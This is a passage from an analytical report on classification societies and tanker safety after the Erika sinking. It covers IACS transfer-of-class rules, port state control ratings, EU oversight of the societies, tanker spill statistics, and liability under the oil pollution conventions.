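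ABS's behaviour fits this account. It sought a joint rule, and its February 2000 proposals included limits on transfers of ships over 15 years old. But a society that did not fear for its income might have proposed the same limits after the *Erika*'s transfer.

Some evidence points the other way. ABS's *Annual Review 1999* says that the society had set requirements above the IACS minimum when necessary. It already sent two surveyors to safety equipment surveys on ships over 15 years old. Its review of 2000 says that its fleet had grown by 4.7 million gross tons to 105 million and that it had won 34 per cent of tankers on order worldwide. This suggests that it could have managed without some old ships. The same review says that ABS had kept its 1994 fee structure for seven years, which may reflect efficiency, as ABS said, or strong price competition.

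In 2001 David Moorhouse, chief executive of Lloyd's Register, blamed slow committees, which could explain the delay as well as fear of losing business could. He admitted that acting without the committees might drive business away, but that does not show that this risk held ABS back. Livingston's judgment does not record a commercial motive either. Other societies may have had a commercial reason to object to fatigue analysis, since an ABS subsidiary sold it.

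Competition explains the unfinished review of 900 ships least well. ABS could have read its own files without imposing a new rule on any owner, although what it found might have led to expensive repairs. It could also have sent the sister ships' results to its surveyors without asking its rivals. Poor internal communication and too little staff time are at least as likely to explain these failures as fear of losing customers.

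## How the societies tightened transfers and surveys

A classification society that tightens its rules alone may lose customers, so the societies had good reason to act together. Before the *Erika* sank, the members of IACS had already done so on transfers by adopting a Transfer of Class Agreement to stop class-hopping. According to the European Parliament's *Maritime safety* (2000), the agreement let a ship's new society issue certificates only after the owner had dealt with every overdue survey and overdue condition of class. The document summarises a European Commission proposal to put this rule into EU law.

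When the *Erika* transferred to RINA under this agreement in 1998, RINA received a list of outstanding work but not the survey file behind it, so it could not easily judge whether the list was complete.

### Promises in Hamburg

On 16 February 2000, two months after the sinking, IACS's board held a special meeting in Hamburg. According to the European Commission, the members agreed to keep their survey records, including thickness measurements, on computer and to pass them to any society that took over a ship. They also agreed to stricter intermediate surveys for tankers over 15 years old and yearly checks of ballast tanks next to heated cargo tanks. The yearly checks would have covered the *Erika*, which carried heated cargo, but RINA's surveyor had looked at those tanks less than three weeks before it sank. A yearly check would not have saved the ship unless somebody had also measured the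 steel.

IACS also agreed that a society's own surveyor should be present when a contractor measures a ship's steel, which ABS already required. The societies were plainly worried about government control. Frank Iarossi, then chairman of ABS, warned in its annual review that the only alternative to strong self-regulation was strong government control. He added that RINA had been under direct government control until a few months earlier. Iarossi had an interest in keeping governments out, but if he was right about RINA, state control did not guarantee good surveys.

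The main survey reforms took effect on 1 July 2001, more than sixteen months after Hamburg. From then on, the intermediate survey of a tanker or bulk carrier over 15 years old had to match the scope of its last special survey, and these ships needed an extensive survey before any transfer, according to Gulf News' *IACS move to enhance class transparency*.

RINA acted faster on its own fleet. MarineLink's *RINA Strikes 22 Ships From Register* (2000) reports that by the end of March 2000 it had withdrawn class from 22 ships, totalling 394,100 gross tons. They included six oil tankers and two bulk carriers, all over 25 years old. A spokesman said that the owners had been unwilling or unable to reach high enough standards. After the *Erika*, RINA probably had more to lose from another sinking than from giving up the survey fees from 22 ships. The removals also suggest that RINA had been too lenient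 with some of these ships, because a ship rarely becomes unacceptable in three months. If another society then accepted them, the removals only moved the danger to that society's fleet.

### Changing society under today's rules

IACS's *Procedure for Transfer of Class* (2021), known as PR1A, now fills 17 pages. If the owner of the fifteen-year-old tanker wanted to leave the society in Tokyo, the transfer would follow these steps.

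| Step | Deadline |
|---|---|
| The owner asks the gaining society in writing for a transfer and authorises it to obtain the ship's class status | None |
| The gaining society notifies the losing society | Two working days after the owner's request |
| The losing society sends the class status, listing overdue surveys and all conditions of class with their due dates | Two working days after it hears from the gaining society |
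| The losing society hands over its survey records, including thickness measurements from the last special survey onwards | One month after it hears from the gaining society |
| The gaining society carries out an entry survey | Before the interim certificate |
| The flag state has a chance to give further instructions | Three working days, before the interim certificate |
| The gaining society issues an interim certificate, and the ship can trade | After the overdue items and the entry survey are complete |
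| The gaining society tells the losing society how, when and where the owner cleared each overdue item | One month after the interim certificate |
| The gaining society reviews the old records and completes the ship's entry into class | None |

The handover of measurements addresses CPEM's main complaint about the *Erika*'s transfer. Under this rule, RINA would have received the readings that Bureau Veritas took at Ravenna in 1997. A gaining society can also ask for the records of the ship's earlier societies, which for the *Erika* were ABS and Nippon Kaiji Kyokai. The losing society must also say how much wastage it allowed in each part of the structure. But PR1A covers only the ship being transferred, so RINA would still have received no information about the other seven tankers in the series.

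The order of the deadlines is a weakness. The list of overdue items arrives within days, but the measurements can take a month, so the entry surveyor may board the tanker without them. The gaining society must review the records before it completes the ship's entry into class, but by then the tanker may already have made several voyages on its interim certificate.

The entry survey grows with the ship's age, from the equivalent of an annual survey for a new ship to a full intermediate or special survey for a fifteen-year-old tanker. The surveyor inspects some ballast tanks once a ship is five years old, and some cargo spaces as well from ten. Every ship aged 20 or more needs a special survey. The gaining society may reuse the losing society's thickness measurements if they are recent enough and it takes some readings of its own to confirm them. For a stand-alone entry survey on the scale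 of a special survey, the measurements can be at most 15 months old. Reusing them saves the owner time and money but makes the gaining society's assessment less independent of the losing society's.

### Who clears the overdue repairs

When a ship under 15 years old changes classification society, the new society can check that the owner has completed any overdue repair or survey. If the ship is 15 or older, the society it is leaving has to make that check.

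Suppose the Tokyo society told the tanker's owner to replace some corroded plating by 1 June, and the owner asks for a transfer on 10 June without having done so. A surveyor from the Tokyo society must accept the repair before the gaining society can issue an interim certificate, so the owner gains nothing on that repair by finding a lenient surveyor elsewhere. This is the case in the earlier calculation where the owner must make the known repairs despite switching societies, and loses money by switching.

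The rule also changes the surveyor's incentives. A society normally judges the repairs of a customer it wants to keep, but here the customer is already leaving, so the society has few fees to protect unless the same manager has other ships with it. It might be too strict, to punish the owner or deter others from leaving. PR1A sends disputes between the two societies to IACS's complaints procedure but gives the owner no right of appeal.

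However, the rule covers only items that are overdue on the day the losing society receives the request. If the tanker's owner applies on 20 May instead of 10 June, nothing is overdue and the condition moves with the ship. The gaining society must enforce the 1 June deadline and the losing society's specification, but its own surveyor decides whether the new plating is good enough. If that surveyor accepted half the work, the owner in the earlier example would make $0.5 million by switching. The measurements that RINA demanded from the *Erika* in November 1999 were not due until January, so its owner could also have switched societies before they were due.

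Liberia, the tanker's flag state, has closed this gap for its own ships. The Liberia Maritime Authority's *Change of Class* (2025) requires gaining societies to follow PR1A with one exception. For ships of any age, the losing society must complete all overdue surveys and close all conditions of class, including those not yet due, before the gaining society issues an interim certificate. If the owner cannot complete a repair in time, Liberia itself decides whether to allow a postponement. The tanker's owner would therefore gain nothing by applying on 20 May without also changing the ship's flag.

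### Ways around the procedure

PR1A depends on the losing society answering. If the Tokyo society does not send the class status within three working days, the gaining society may use the owner's copy. The interim certificate must then carry a reminder that the rules on overdue items still apply, but the ship can trade in the meantime. A dishonest owner could supply an old copy that omits the latest conditions.

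Conditions from a very recent survey can also arrive late, even from a society that answers promptly. If a condition is already overdue when it arrives, the ship must deal with it at the first port of call or sail straight to a suitable port without trading. Otherwise it loses the interim certificate. A late or missing list is therefore more likely to let the owner delay a repair by a voyage or two than avoid it permanently, though a short delay may be all the owner needs if the ship is a tanker close to scrapping.

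A larger gap is that PR1A binds only societies that undergo audits under IACS's quality scheme, and only for ships that the losing society reports as complying with IACS's rules. The Croatian Register of Shipping admits other ships under a separate procedure, PR1D, as its *Transfer of class requirements* explains. PR1A doesn't require an outside society to send its list or its measurements, so the gaining society may have to judge an old hull without knowing its history. The Polish Register of Shipping's 2025 rules narrow the gap a little by also applying the transfer procedure to any society that the EU recognises.

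PR1A also does not stop the tanker's owner from moving in the other direction, from an IACS member to an outside society that requires very little. The procedure would then no longer apply, and only insurers, charterers and governments might still object.

An owner could also wait out the two societies' duties, which continue while a ship's class is suspended and end six months after it is withdrawn. Few owners could afford to keep a working ship out of class and uninsured that long, but waiting costs much less when freight rates are low and the ship would have been idle anyway.

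ABS's *TOC Instructions for Owners* promises a free condition survey for ships over 15 years old before a transfer of class begins. The survey helps ABS turn away a bad ship, as RINA did when it first saw the *Erika*. But the owner also learns what ABS would probably demand, and an owner who got the same service from several societies could compare their demands before choosing.

IACS's *Technical Background (TB) documents for PRs issued after 1 July 2009* (2025) records three amendments to PR1A since the 2021 text. The first took effect in July 2024 and lets surveyors of some oil tankers inspect the spaces around a cargo tank instead of its interior if the tank has no internal framing. The other two took effect on 1 January 2026. One requires more plans for passenger ships, because the European Commission was concerned that fire safety plans were not always available after a transfer. The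 other clarifies which societies count as subject to quality audits. None of the amendments alters the deadlines, the rule for ships 15 years or older, or the use of the owner's records.

### Closer surveys of old tankers

The Hamburg measures added to existing rules. Since 1993 MARPOL, the main convention on pollution from ships, has required larger tankers to undergo an Enhanced Survey Programme, with stricter hull inspections as the ship ages. From 1996 the programme covered all tankers over 500 tonnes. The European Commission credited it with a significant reduction in oil spills, citing yearly totals for oil lost through structural failures, fires and explosions. These totals are weak evidence because ship designs and port inspections were changing at the same time and a single ship can dominate a year's total. The *Erika* had its special survey in 1998, well after the programme began.

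Since 2001 an old tanker has had something close to a special survey every two or three years instead of every five. The change gives corrosion less time to develop unseen. It would not have helped in the *Erika* and *Prestige* disasters, because the ships sank about 16 and 18 months after their last special surveys, before either was due for its next intermediate survey. For those two ships, the quality of the special survey and the annual checks mattered more than an extra inspection would have.

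The same set of rules includes a companion procedure, PR1C, which automatically suspends a ship's class when its surveys are overdue. Members write this procedure into their own rules, as CRS does in its *Rules for the Classification of Ships* (2026). Because suspension is automatic, no surveyor has to choose between enforcing a deadline and keeping a customer, though the societies kept their discretion over late repairs.

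### Common rules for new hulls

In its review of 1999, ABS warned that competition between shipyards was producing a generation of lightly built, short-lived ships.

IACS responded with the Common Structural Rules, a set of minimum requirements for the hulls of double-hull oil tankers and bulk carriers. They apply to ships contracted for construction on or after 1 April 2006. Each society may require more than the minimum.

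The common rules also make transfers safer. The owner of a ship built to them must give the gaining society plans showing each structural part's original thickness and the thickness at which it needs replacing. A tanker that is fifteen years old today would normally have such plans. Having specific figures for the ship leaves less room for arguing from a general tolerance, as happened when the *Erika* received thinner deck plates, but the surveyor still has to find the thin steel.

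### Audits of the societies

IACS's Quality System Certification Scheme (QSCS) tests whether a society follows IACS's rules and has a proper system for managing the quality of its work. According to IACS's *Case COMP/39416 Ship Classification*, auditors employed by IACS's own secretariat company assessed the members in 2009, and the chairman of IACS's council issued the statements of compliance. IACS promised to hand this work to independent, accredited certification bodies by January 2011.

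This kind of audit is well suited to finding a society that examines thickness measurements only after the ship has gone back to sea, as RINA did with the *Erika*. It is much less likely to reveal a crack that a surveyor missed, because the auditors examine how the society works, not the condition of every ship.

Each society chooses its own auditor, and an auditor who wants to keep a client has a reason to be lenient. Letting shipowners choose their society creates the same weakness. IACS has supported a further check, and its *Annual Review 2020* (2021) describes steps to develop IQARB, a review body that takes account of how well the certification bodies have audited the societies and issues factual statements. This may help, but each added layer relies on the records of the layer below, much as the oil companies' inspectors relied on RINA's survey of the *Erika*.

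### The competition case

IACS moved to outside auditors because of a dispute about competition. Joint rules can protect strict societies from lenient ones, but an association of competitors can also use them to keep newcomers out. A society outside IACS has much less to offer a shipowner, because a club such as Gard normally approves only IACS members.

In May 2009 the European Commission sent IACS a preliminary assessment. It thought IACS might have broken the EU's rules against restrictive business practices by preventing other societies from joining, according to the Commission's *Commission paves way for more competition in ship classification market* (2009). IACS did not admit any infringement. It offered commitments, and the Commission gave interested parties a month to comment on them, as European Sources Online reports. On 14 October 2009 the Commission made the commitments legally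 binding.

IACS promised to judge every applicant by the same ten published criteria. A member must be able to write and maintain its own rules, have enough surveyors of its own for the fleet it classes, be independent of shipowners and shipbuilders, and comply with QSCS. A society that lacks only a record of contributing to IACS's technical work can join at once but cannot vote until it has contributed for three years. An independent board hears appeals from societies that IACS rejects, suspends or expels.

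Societies outside IACS also gained rights. They can ask an accredited body to audit them under QSCS and can join IACS's technical working groups with the same access to information as members, though the members decide which proposals go forward. IACS must publish its technical rules and the reasoning behind them, and any society may copy the rules into its own rulebook for free. IACS takes no responsibility for whether those societies apply the rules properly.

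The Commission did not object to joint safety rules as such. In 2000 it had proposed making the main transfer rule compulsory and had complained that societies of varying standards were proliferating. Its demand nine years later that IACS open up is consistent with that complaint if admission depends on quality. IACS's chairman welcomed the decision, saying it would let the association go on contributing to safety, according to Agence Europe's *Commission accepts IACS' pledges on ship classification* (2009).

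The commitments do not seem to have opened IACS much to other societies. It had ten members in 2001 and twelve in 2024. IACS also records which non-members took part in each revision of its rules, and it lists none for any of the eight revisions of PR1A from July 2015 to November 2024. Small societies may lack the staff for committee work, or see little point in helping to write a transfer rule that does not bind them.

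## How port states and the European Union police the societies

IACS's transfer rules and quality audits rely largely on the classification societies' own records. Port state control adds a check by a government inspector whom neither the shipowner nor the society chose.

The Paris MoU began in 1982 as a voluntary agreement between maritime authorities. It has 28 members, though it suspended Russia in 2022, and EU law requires those in the EU to do their share of the inspections. According to the Paris MoU's *Annual Report 2025* (2026), inspectors carried out 16,474 inspections in 2025, found deficiencies in 9,879 of them and detained the ship in 688. The detention rate of 4.18 per cent was well above its pre-pandemic level, and the Paris MoU could not trace the rise to any one kind of defect.

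### Choosing a ship and inspecting it

Inspectors choose ships mainly by risk profile, which depends on the ship's type, age, flag, society, operating company and inspection record. Under the European Union's *Directive of the European Parliament and of the Council amending Directive 2009/16/EC* (2024), a high-risk ship is due for inspection six months after its last one, a standard-risk ship after 12 months and a low-risk ship after 36.

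An initial inspection covers the certificates and the general condition of the ship, including the engine room and the crew's quarters. If the inspector finds clear grounds for concern, a more detailed inspection follows. High-risk ships, and tankers over 12 years old, get an expanded inspection, which at least two inspectors should carry out if possible. The fifteen-year-old tanker would therefore get an expanded inspection when one fell due at Rotterdam. But the directive specifies that an inspection "is not a survey", so the Dutch officials would not repeat the work of the society in Tokyo.

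A ship with serious defects may not leave until the owner corrects them, unless the port state lets it sail to a repair yard. The Paris MoU's *Guidelines on detention and action taken* (2026) leave the decision to detain to the inspector's professional judgement and warn against using the procedures as a checklist. The Paris MoU publishes the result for every ship, so the tanker's insurers and charterers can look it up.

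Under the 2024 directive, a ship detained for the third time within 24 months, or within 36 months if its flag has a poor record, is banned from EU ports for at least three months. A second ban lasts at least one year, and a third at least two years. After a third ban, the ship can return only if, among other conditions, an EU-recognised society has issued its certificates. Port states in the Paris MoU banned 19 ships in 2025.

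### When a detention counts against the society

A detention may be the fault of the crew, the owner or the society, and the Paris MoU's *Criteria for Responsibility Assessment of Recognised Organisations (ROs)* set out how the inspector decides which. A defect can count against a society only if that society carried out the last survey for the relevant certificate.

Suppose the society in Tokyo surveyed the tanker on 1 March, and Dutch inspectors detain it on 10 July for a badly corroded deck and a broken fire main, the pipe that carries water for fighting fires. The corrosion counts against the society unless it clearly developed after the survey, which is hard to argue when only four months have passed. Equipment defects are presumed to count against the society only for 90 days after a survey, and 131 have passed, so the fire main counts only if it was clearly defective on 1 March. Accidental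 damage does not count against the society.

The strict rule on corrosion makes sense because special surveys exist to find steel thinned by corrosion, but the rule helps only if the inspector sees the steel.

Inspectors blame societies for a fairly small share of detentions. The annual report attributes 101 detentions in 2025, about one in seven, to societies whose ships had at least ten inspections. The true share may be lower because two societies can be responsible for the same detention.

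### From detentions to a rating

The Paris MoU rates each society on three years of inspections, provided there were at least 60. It allows for chance by calculating two limits:

upper limit = N × p + 0.5 + z × √(N × p × (1 − p))

lower limit = N × p − 0.5 − z × √(N × p × (1 − p))

N is the number of inspections, and p is the share of them that may reasonably end in a detention attributed to the society. The Paris MoU sets p at 0.02 and z at 1.645, which corresponds to 95 per cent confidence. A society with more detentions than the upper limit is rated low, one with fewer than the lower limit is rated high, and one in between is rated medium.

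The Bulgarian Register of Shipping had 273 inspections between 2023 and 2025. Two per cent of that is 5.46 detentions, and the allowance for chance brings the upper limit to 9.8, which the Paris MoU rounds to 10. The society had 11 detentions, so its rating is low. The Isthmus Bureau of Shipping had 214 inspections and an upper limit of 8.1. It kept a medium rating with seven detentions, but two more would have made it low.

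The limits are very generous for the large societies. ABS had five detentions in 6,270 inspections, and Nippon Kaiji Kyokai had 42 in 8,908, a rate about six times as high. Both have a high rating because the limits for that rating were 107 and 156 detentions, respectively. Part of the difference may come from the age and type of the ships they class. But the rating, like class itself, is a threshold, so an owner or insurer who looks only at the rating cannot see the difference.

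The Paris MoU (2026) has used these results to choose which ships to inspect since 1 July 2026. Of the 32 entries, 11 are rated high, 18 medium and three low. One of the low entries is a group of unnamed "other" organisations.

### What a low rating does to a ship

A ship with five or more points is high-risk, according to the Danish Maritime Authority's *Ship risk profile*. Suppose port states have detained the tanker twice in the past three years, its manager has a medium rating, and the Tokyo society has a high rating. Liberia has a good record as a flag state. If the owner moved the ship from the Tokyo society to one with a low rating, the score would change as follows.

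| Factor | Possible points | With the Tokyo society | With a low-rated society |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tanker, bulk carrier or passenger ship | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Over 12 years old | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Flag on the black list | 1 or 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Society rated low or very low | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Company rated low or very low | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Two or more detentions in 36 months | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| **Total** | | **4** | **5** |

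The move would make the tanker a high-risk ship and cut the time between inspections from 12 months to six. Without the two detentions, the score would rise only from three to four, and the tanker would remain a standard-risk ship. The society's rating therefore makes inspections of a bad ship more frequent only when the ship's score is near the high-risk threshold.

The choice of society matters more to a good ship. Low-risk status requires a society with a high rating and EU recognition, along with a good flag, a good company and a clean recent record. A low-risk tanker that moved to a medium-rated society would be due for inspection every 12 months instead of every 36. This gives careful owners, and others who want fewer inspections, a reason to choose a well-rated society.

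Deutsche Flagge's *Ranking*, a page from the German flag administration, explains that ships classed by low-rated societies get more frequent and more thorough inspections. More thorough inspections are likely to find more defects, so a low-rated society may have trouble improving its rating even if its surveys improve.

### New ratings from 2027

The Paris MoU will replace this method on 6 July 2027. Under its *Information on new RO performance calculation*, a society will be rated high if its detention rate is below the average for all societies, low if its rate is at least twice the average, and medium otherwise.

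This will be much harder on the leading societies. In 2025 the average was 0.43 per cent and RINA's rate was 0.44 per cent (11 in 2,473), so RINA would have lost the high rating it now holds, and its low-risk ships would have lost their 36-month interval. The average also changes, so a society whose rate stays the same while its rivals improve will eventually drop to a lower rating.

Inspectors will also stop deciding whether the society was at fault. They will link each serious defect to a certificate, and the detention will count against the society that issued or endorsed that certificate. This removes a judgement on which inspectors may differ, but detentions will also count against a society for damage it didn't cause, such as a fire door that the crew broke the week before. The comparison with RINA's present figures is therefore only rough. Inspectors began recording the links in January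 2026, and the ratings will not use three full years of the new data until July 2029.

The date matches the 6 July 2027 deadline that EU Monitor's *Directive 2024/3099* (2024) gives for EU countries to apply the 2024 directive. The directive also changes the points so that a ship's own record counts for more. A tanker will get one point for its type instead of two, while a ship will gain one point for having more than six deficiencies in a single inspection and another for having more than two environmental ones.

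### Recognition by the European Union

Port states judge a society by the ships it classes, and the EU also examines the society itself. The EU adopted common rules for classification societies in 1994. In 2001, after the *Erika* sank, it tightened them and gave the European Commission power over which societies member states could use. In 2009 it replaced those rules with a regulation that binds the societies directly and a directive on how member states supervise them.

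*Regulation (EC) No 391/2009* requires a European Union member state that wants to use a new society to ask the European Commission to recognise it. The Commission and that state then check whether the society meets the minimum criteria. Once recognised, the society can also make agreements with other member states (European Commission, 2016).

The Commission must reassess every recognised society at least every two years. It can visit branch offices, read files and inspect ships at random, whatever their flag. A society may not use its contracts to keep the Commission out, and shipowners must accept Commission inspectors aboard to get a certificate. These powers are stronger than an insurer's. An insurer can usually see the files on the ships it covers, but the Commission can compare how one society treats many customers.

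The European Maritime Safety Agency (EMSA) does the technical work. Between June 2009 and the end of 2014 it made 31 visits to head offices and 66 to branch offices, but inspected only 14 ships, or fewer than three a year across eleven societies, according to the European Parliament's *Common rules and standards for ship inspection and survey organisations. Recast* (2016), a summary of the Commission's review. EMSA evidently examined how the societies managed their work, much as IACS's auditors do, and only occasionally checked whether a surveyor had missed something.

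The regulation also made the recognised societies set up a joint body to assess and certify their quality systems. This body, a non-profit company called QACE, opened in London in November 2010. It is supposed to be independent of commercial and political interests, and the Commission was broadly satisfied with it by 2016.

The regulation gives legal force to duties much like those in PR1A, IACS's transfer procedure. When a ship changes class, the societies must share information about it. Under Article 10, if the ship has lost class or is changing it for safety reasons, the new society must let the flag state say whether a full inspection is needed before issuing statutory certificates. But societies do not have to publish conditions of class that are not yet overdue, so RINA's demand for measurements from the *Erika* by January 2000 would have stayed private until after the ship had sunk.

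The European Union's *Directive 2009/15/EC of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2009) governs how member states work with the societies, including the liability terms in their agreements. Member states must monitor the societies that work for them, and the European Maritime Safety Agency (EMSA) visits the states to check whether they do, according to its *Visits to Member States in respect of their monitoring of Recognised Organisations*.

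### Penalties on paper and in practice

If a society falls short, the Commission first orders it to correct the problem. It can then fine the society for serious or repeated failures, and add periodic penalties until the society complies. The fines and periodic penalties together may not exceed 5 per cent of the society's average turnover from the regulated work over three years. The Commission must withdraw recognition from a society if its failures become an unacceptable threat to safety or the environment, or if it tries to insure itself against the fines, since insurance would weaken the penalty.

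The European Commission published the procedure and the method of calculating fines in 2014. The European Parliament's summary of the 2016 review records no fines, and no later fine seems to have become public. The Commission reported that the societies had cooperated and that their performance since 2009 had been "fair" to "high" by its own criteria. The Commission thought it was too early to judge the law's effect.

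The Commission may have imposed no fines because orders to correct problems were enough, or because it was reluctant to punish societies that member states depend on. Withdrawing recognition would be harder still, because a large society certifies thousands of ships, whose owners would all need another society at once. The power to fine exists partly to give the Commission a smaller penalty it can realistically use.

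The harshest public action against a society was a response to the war in Ukraine, not to bad surveys. In October 2022, EU sanctions barred ships certified by the Russian Maritime Register of Shipping from EU ports. The law firm GVZH describes the effect in *The Removal of RMRS from Transport Malta's list of Authorised Classification Societies*. Lloyd's List's *Russian class society remains EU 'recognised organisation'* reports that the register was at one point under financial sanctions while EU safety law still entitled it to act for member states. In the Paris MoU's latest ratings, the register had a high rating and no attributed detentions in 146 inspections.

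The EU revised four directives on maritime safety in 2024, according to the European Parliament's *Port State control* (2024). They cover port state control, flag states, accident investigation and pollution from ships. The package left out the 2009 regulation on the societies.

### Fewer spills, with several possible causes

Tanker spills have become much rarer, but the reforms that followed the *Erika* and the *Prestige* may not explain the decline. The yearly counts in ITOPF's *Oil Tanker Spill Statistics 2025* (2026) yield these averages.

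| Years | Spills of 7 tonnes or more, per year | Of which over 700 tonnes |
|---|---|---|
| 1970–79 | 78.8 | 24.5 |
| 1980–89 | 45.4 | 9.4 |
| 1990–94 | 43.8 | 10.2 |
| 1995–99 | 27.8 | 5.2 |
| 2000–04 | 21.6 | 3.8 |
| 2005–09 | 14.6 | 2.6 |
| 2010–14 | 6.8 | 1.8 |
| 2015–19 | 5.8 | 1.8 |
| 2020–25 | 7.2 | 2.3 |

The number of spills is a better guide than the tonnage, because one collision in 2018 accounts for about 70 per cent of all the oil spilt in the 2010s. Both measures fell while the seaborne oil trade was growing, but the decline has stopped. There were six spills of over 700 tonnes in 2024, the most in any year since 1997.

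The timing does not suggest that the societies' reforms were the main cause of the decline. Most of the decline since the 1970s came before the *Erika* sank. The average fell by 37 per cent between the first and second halves of the 1990s, and by 22 per cent in the next five years, when stricter surveys began in July 2001. The sharpest fall, 53 per cent, came around 2010.

Other changes fit those dates at least as well. In 1990, after the *Exxon Valdez* spilled about 37,000 tonnes of oil in Alaska, the United States passed a law that greatly increased shipowners' liability and began to phase out single-hulled tankers from its waters. International rules required double hulls on new tankers ordered from 1993, and governments brought forward the phase-out of most single-hulled tankers after the two European disasters. Oil companies began to share their inspection reports in the 1990s, so an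 owner rejected by one company found it harder to persuade another.

Fleet renewal overlaps with all of these. Tankers over 20 years old accounted for most losses in the 1990s, so scrapping them would have reduced losses even if surveyors had not inspected the remaining ships more thoroughly.

The causes of spills are a better test of the societies' reforms than the dates, because surveys of a ship's steel should mainly prevent hull failures. ITOPF found that the share of spills caused by hull failure dropped significantly after the 1990s. Better surveys could explain this drop, and it is the best evidence in the figures that the reforms worked. But a newer fleet would produce the same result, and double hulls could also contribute, because they can keep the oil in when the outer plating cracks.

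Even perfect surveys would have had a limited effect on the total number of spills. Of the 466 spills of over 700 tonnes since 1970 with a known cause, hull failure caused 60, or about 13 per cent, while groundings and collisions caused 294. The share caused by groundings fell from 30 per cent in the 1970s to 8 per cent since 2010, while the total number of spills fell by more than 90 per cent. Surveying a ship's hull does little to prevent groundings, so something else must explain that part of the improvement. The societies' reforms probably helped to reduce hull failures, but they cannot account for most of the decline.

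### Whether inspections prevent casualties

Members of the Tokyo MoU, the port state control agreement for Asia and the Pacific, carried out 35,546 inspections in 2025. An announcement, *Tokyo MoU releases their PSC Annual Report for 2025*, treats a falling casualty rate and its "strong correlation" with the detention rate as proof that inspections work. The correlation does not prove this, because both rates would also fall if ships improved for another reason, such as fleet renewal.

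Records of individual ships, such as those Knapp studied, are more informative than regional totals. But inspectors choose the worst ships, so inspected ships can have more accidents than others even though inspection makes each of them safer. Knapp advised treating changes and withdrawals of class as warning signs, which implies that the methods of the time were overlooking some dangerous ships. The EU's 2024 directive partly does this by requiring another inspection of any ship that has lost class for safety reasons since its last inspection, however recent that was. A ship that has only changed society does not need one, so an owner who switches societies before the surveyor can recommend suspension still avoids the extra inspection.

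The more serious limit, which the *Erika* exposed, is that port inspectors rarely see inside tanks. The five most common specific deficiencies in 2025 concerned safety management, fire doors, crew employment agreements, engine room cleanliness, and electrical installations, all of which an inspector can check without opening a tank.

A society's rating therefore mostly measures defects visible from the deck, the engine room and the crew's quarters. Those defects matter, since fires kill sailors, and an owner who neglects fire doors may well neglect ballast tanks too. But ABS's five detentions in 6,270 inspections provide very little evidence of how well its surveyors examine steel inside tanks. If ABS had had a similar record in 2002, the *Prestige* would have looked like a ship that port states could safely leave alone.

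## Who pays when a certificate was wrong

Suppose the surveyor from Tokyo misses some badly corroded steel, the tanker breaks up off Brittany, and the oil does $500 million of damage. The owner's club pays first, then oil importers. The society may well pay nothing, even though its surveyor's mistake led to the spill. French courts have made a classification society contribute after a spill, but American and English courts have mostly protected the societies.

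### Strict liability with a cap

The 1992 Civil Liability Convention makes the shipowner strictly liable for oil pollution from a tanker. Claimants must show that the oil came from the ship and caused their loss, but not that anyone was careless. The owner avoids liability only in a few cases, such as when the spill resulted from an act of war or was caused entirely by an outsider's sabotage.

In return, the convention caps what the owner must pay. The cap is 4.51 million special drawing rights (SDR) for a ship of up to 5,000 gross tons, plus 631 for each further ton, up to a maximum of 89.77 million. For a tanker of 60,000 gross tons, this gives

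4.51 million + 55,000 × 631 = 39.2 million SDR, or about $55 million.

The owner loses the cap only if it personally intended the damage, or acted recklessly and knew that such damage would probably result.

Two international funds add to this sum. Governments agreed to create the second after the *Prestige* sank, and not every country has joined it.

| Source of money | Total available, including the rows above | Who pays |
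|---|---|---|
| Shipowner | 39.2 million SDR (about $55 million) | The owner's club |
| 1992 Fund | 203 million SDR (about $285 million) | Companies that receive more than 150,000 tonnes of oil a year by sea |
| Supplementary Fund | 750 million SDR (about $1.06 billion) | Such companies in the countries that have joined |

France has joined both funds, so victims in Brittany could recover the whole $500 million today if the funds accepted their claims. The club would pay 11 per cent and the oil importers the rest. The victims of the *Erika* and the *Prestige* could claim from only the first two sources, and the 1992 Fund's limit was lower then.

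The convention also bars victims from claiming against the crew, the pilot, the manager, the charterer, salvors and anyone outside the crew who "performs services for the ship". Lawyers call this channelling, because it directs claims to the owner. It gives victims one defendant with one insurer and spares everyone else from buying cover for the same spill. But it also gives the others less reason to be careful. They lose the protection only if they intended the damage, or were reckless and knew that it would probably result.

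Channelling does not stop the owner from suing a third party to recover what it has paid, and a club that has paid on the owner's behalf can try to do the same. But the contract between the owner and the society usually restricts such claims against the society. For many years, for example, Det Norske Veritas's rules capped its liability at ten times the fee for the service, up to $2 million. If the fee was $50,000, a club that had paid $55 million could recover at most $500,000. A term like this binds the owner who signed the contract, and usually a club claiming in the owner's place, but not those outside the contract, such as a fishing village.

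### Whether a society is on the protected list

The list does not mention classification societies. A society might count as performing a service for the ship, because it inspects the ship at the owner's request and for a fee. But the phrase about services comes straight after the word "pilot", so it could cover only people who help to operate the ship. That reading would exclude surveyors, who issue certificates that outsiders rely on.

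In January 2008 courts in New York and Paris reached opposite results. The New York court dismissed Spain's claim against ABS over the *Prestige*. IOPC Funds (2009) records that the court found ABS was on the list and that the convention allowed Spain to sue it only in Spanish courts. An appeal court reversed the dismissal in June 2009. US courts are unlikely to settle what the list means, because the United States has never joined the convention.

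The Paris judges in the *Erika* case held that the convention protected none of the defendants. According to the CMI Database, a collection of maritime judgments, the French appeal court changed this in 2010 for the oil company Total, which it treated as a protected charterer, but left RINA liable.

### RINA's conviction

The *Erika* case was a criminal prosecution in which victims could also claim damages. The Court of Cassation, France's highest court for such cases, ruled on it in September 2012. It upheld the convictions of RINA, Total and the two men who managed the owning company and Panship, and held that none of them could use the channelling rule (de Sentenac and Maslin, *A sea change*, 2014).

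The court relied on the exception for recklessness. The CMI Database gives its reasoning most fully for Total, which had inspected, or vetted, the ship itself. Proper vetting would have shown that the *Erika* was unfit for the Atlantic in stormy weather and revealed irregularities pointing to more serious defects. The appeal court had treated the inadequate vetting as mere negligence because Total did not know that pollution was probable. The Court of Cassation disagreed and removed Total's protection. It expressly kept almost all of the rest of the appeal judgment, including RINA's liability.

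The case against RINA rested on its surveys. According to ITIC, court-appointed experts concluded that the corrosion in the No. 2 tanks was well beyond what a society could accept, and that RINA should have detected it in 1999. The ruling leaves open whether a society would be liable in France for an ordinary mistake, because the recklessness exception applies even to people on the protected list. A French law of 2013 confirmed that the 1992 convention governs civil liability for such spills, so the list would again be at issue in a future claim.

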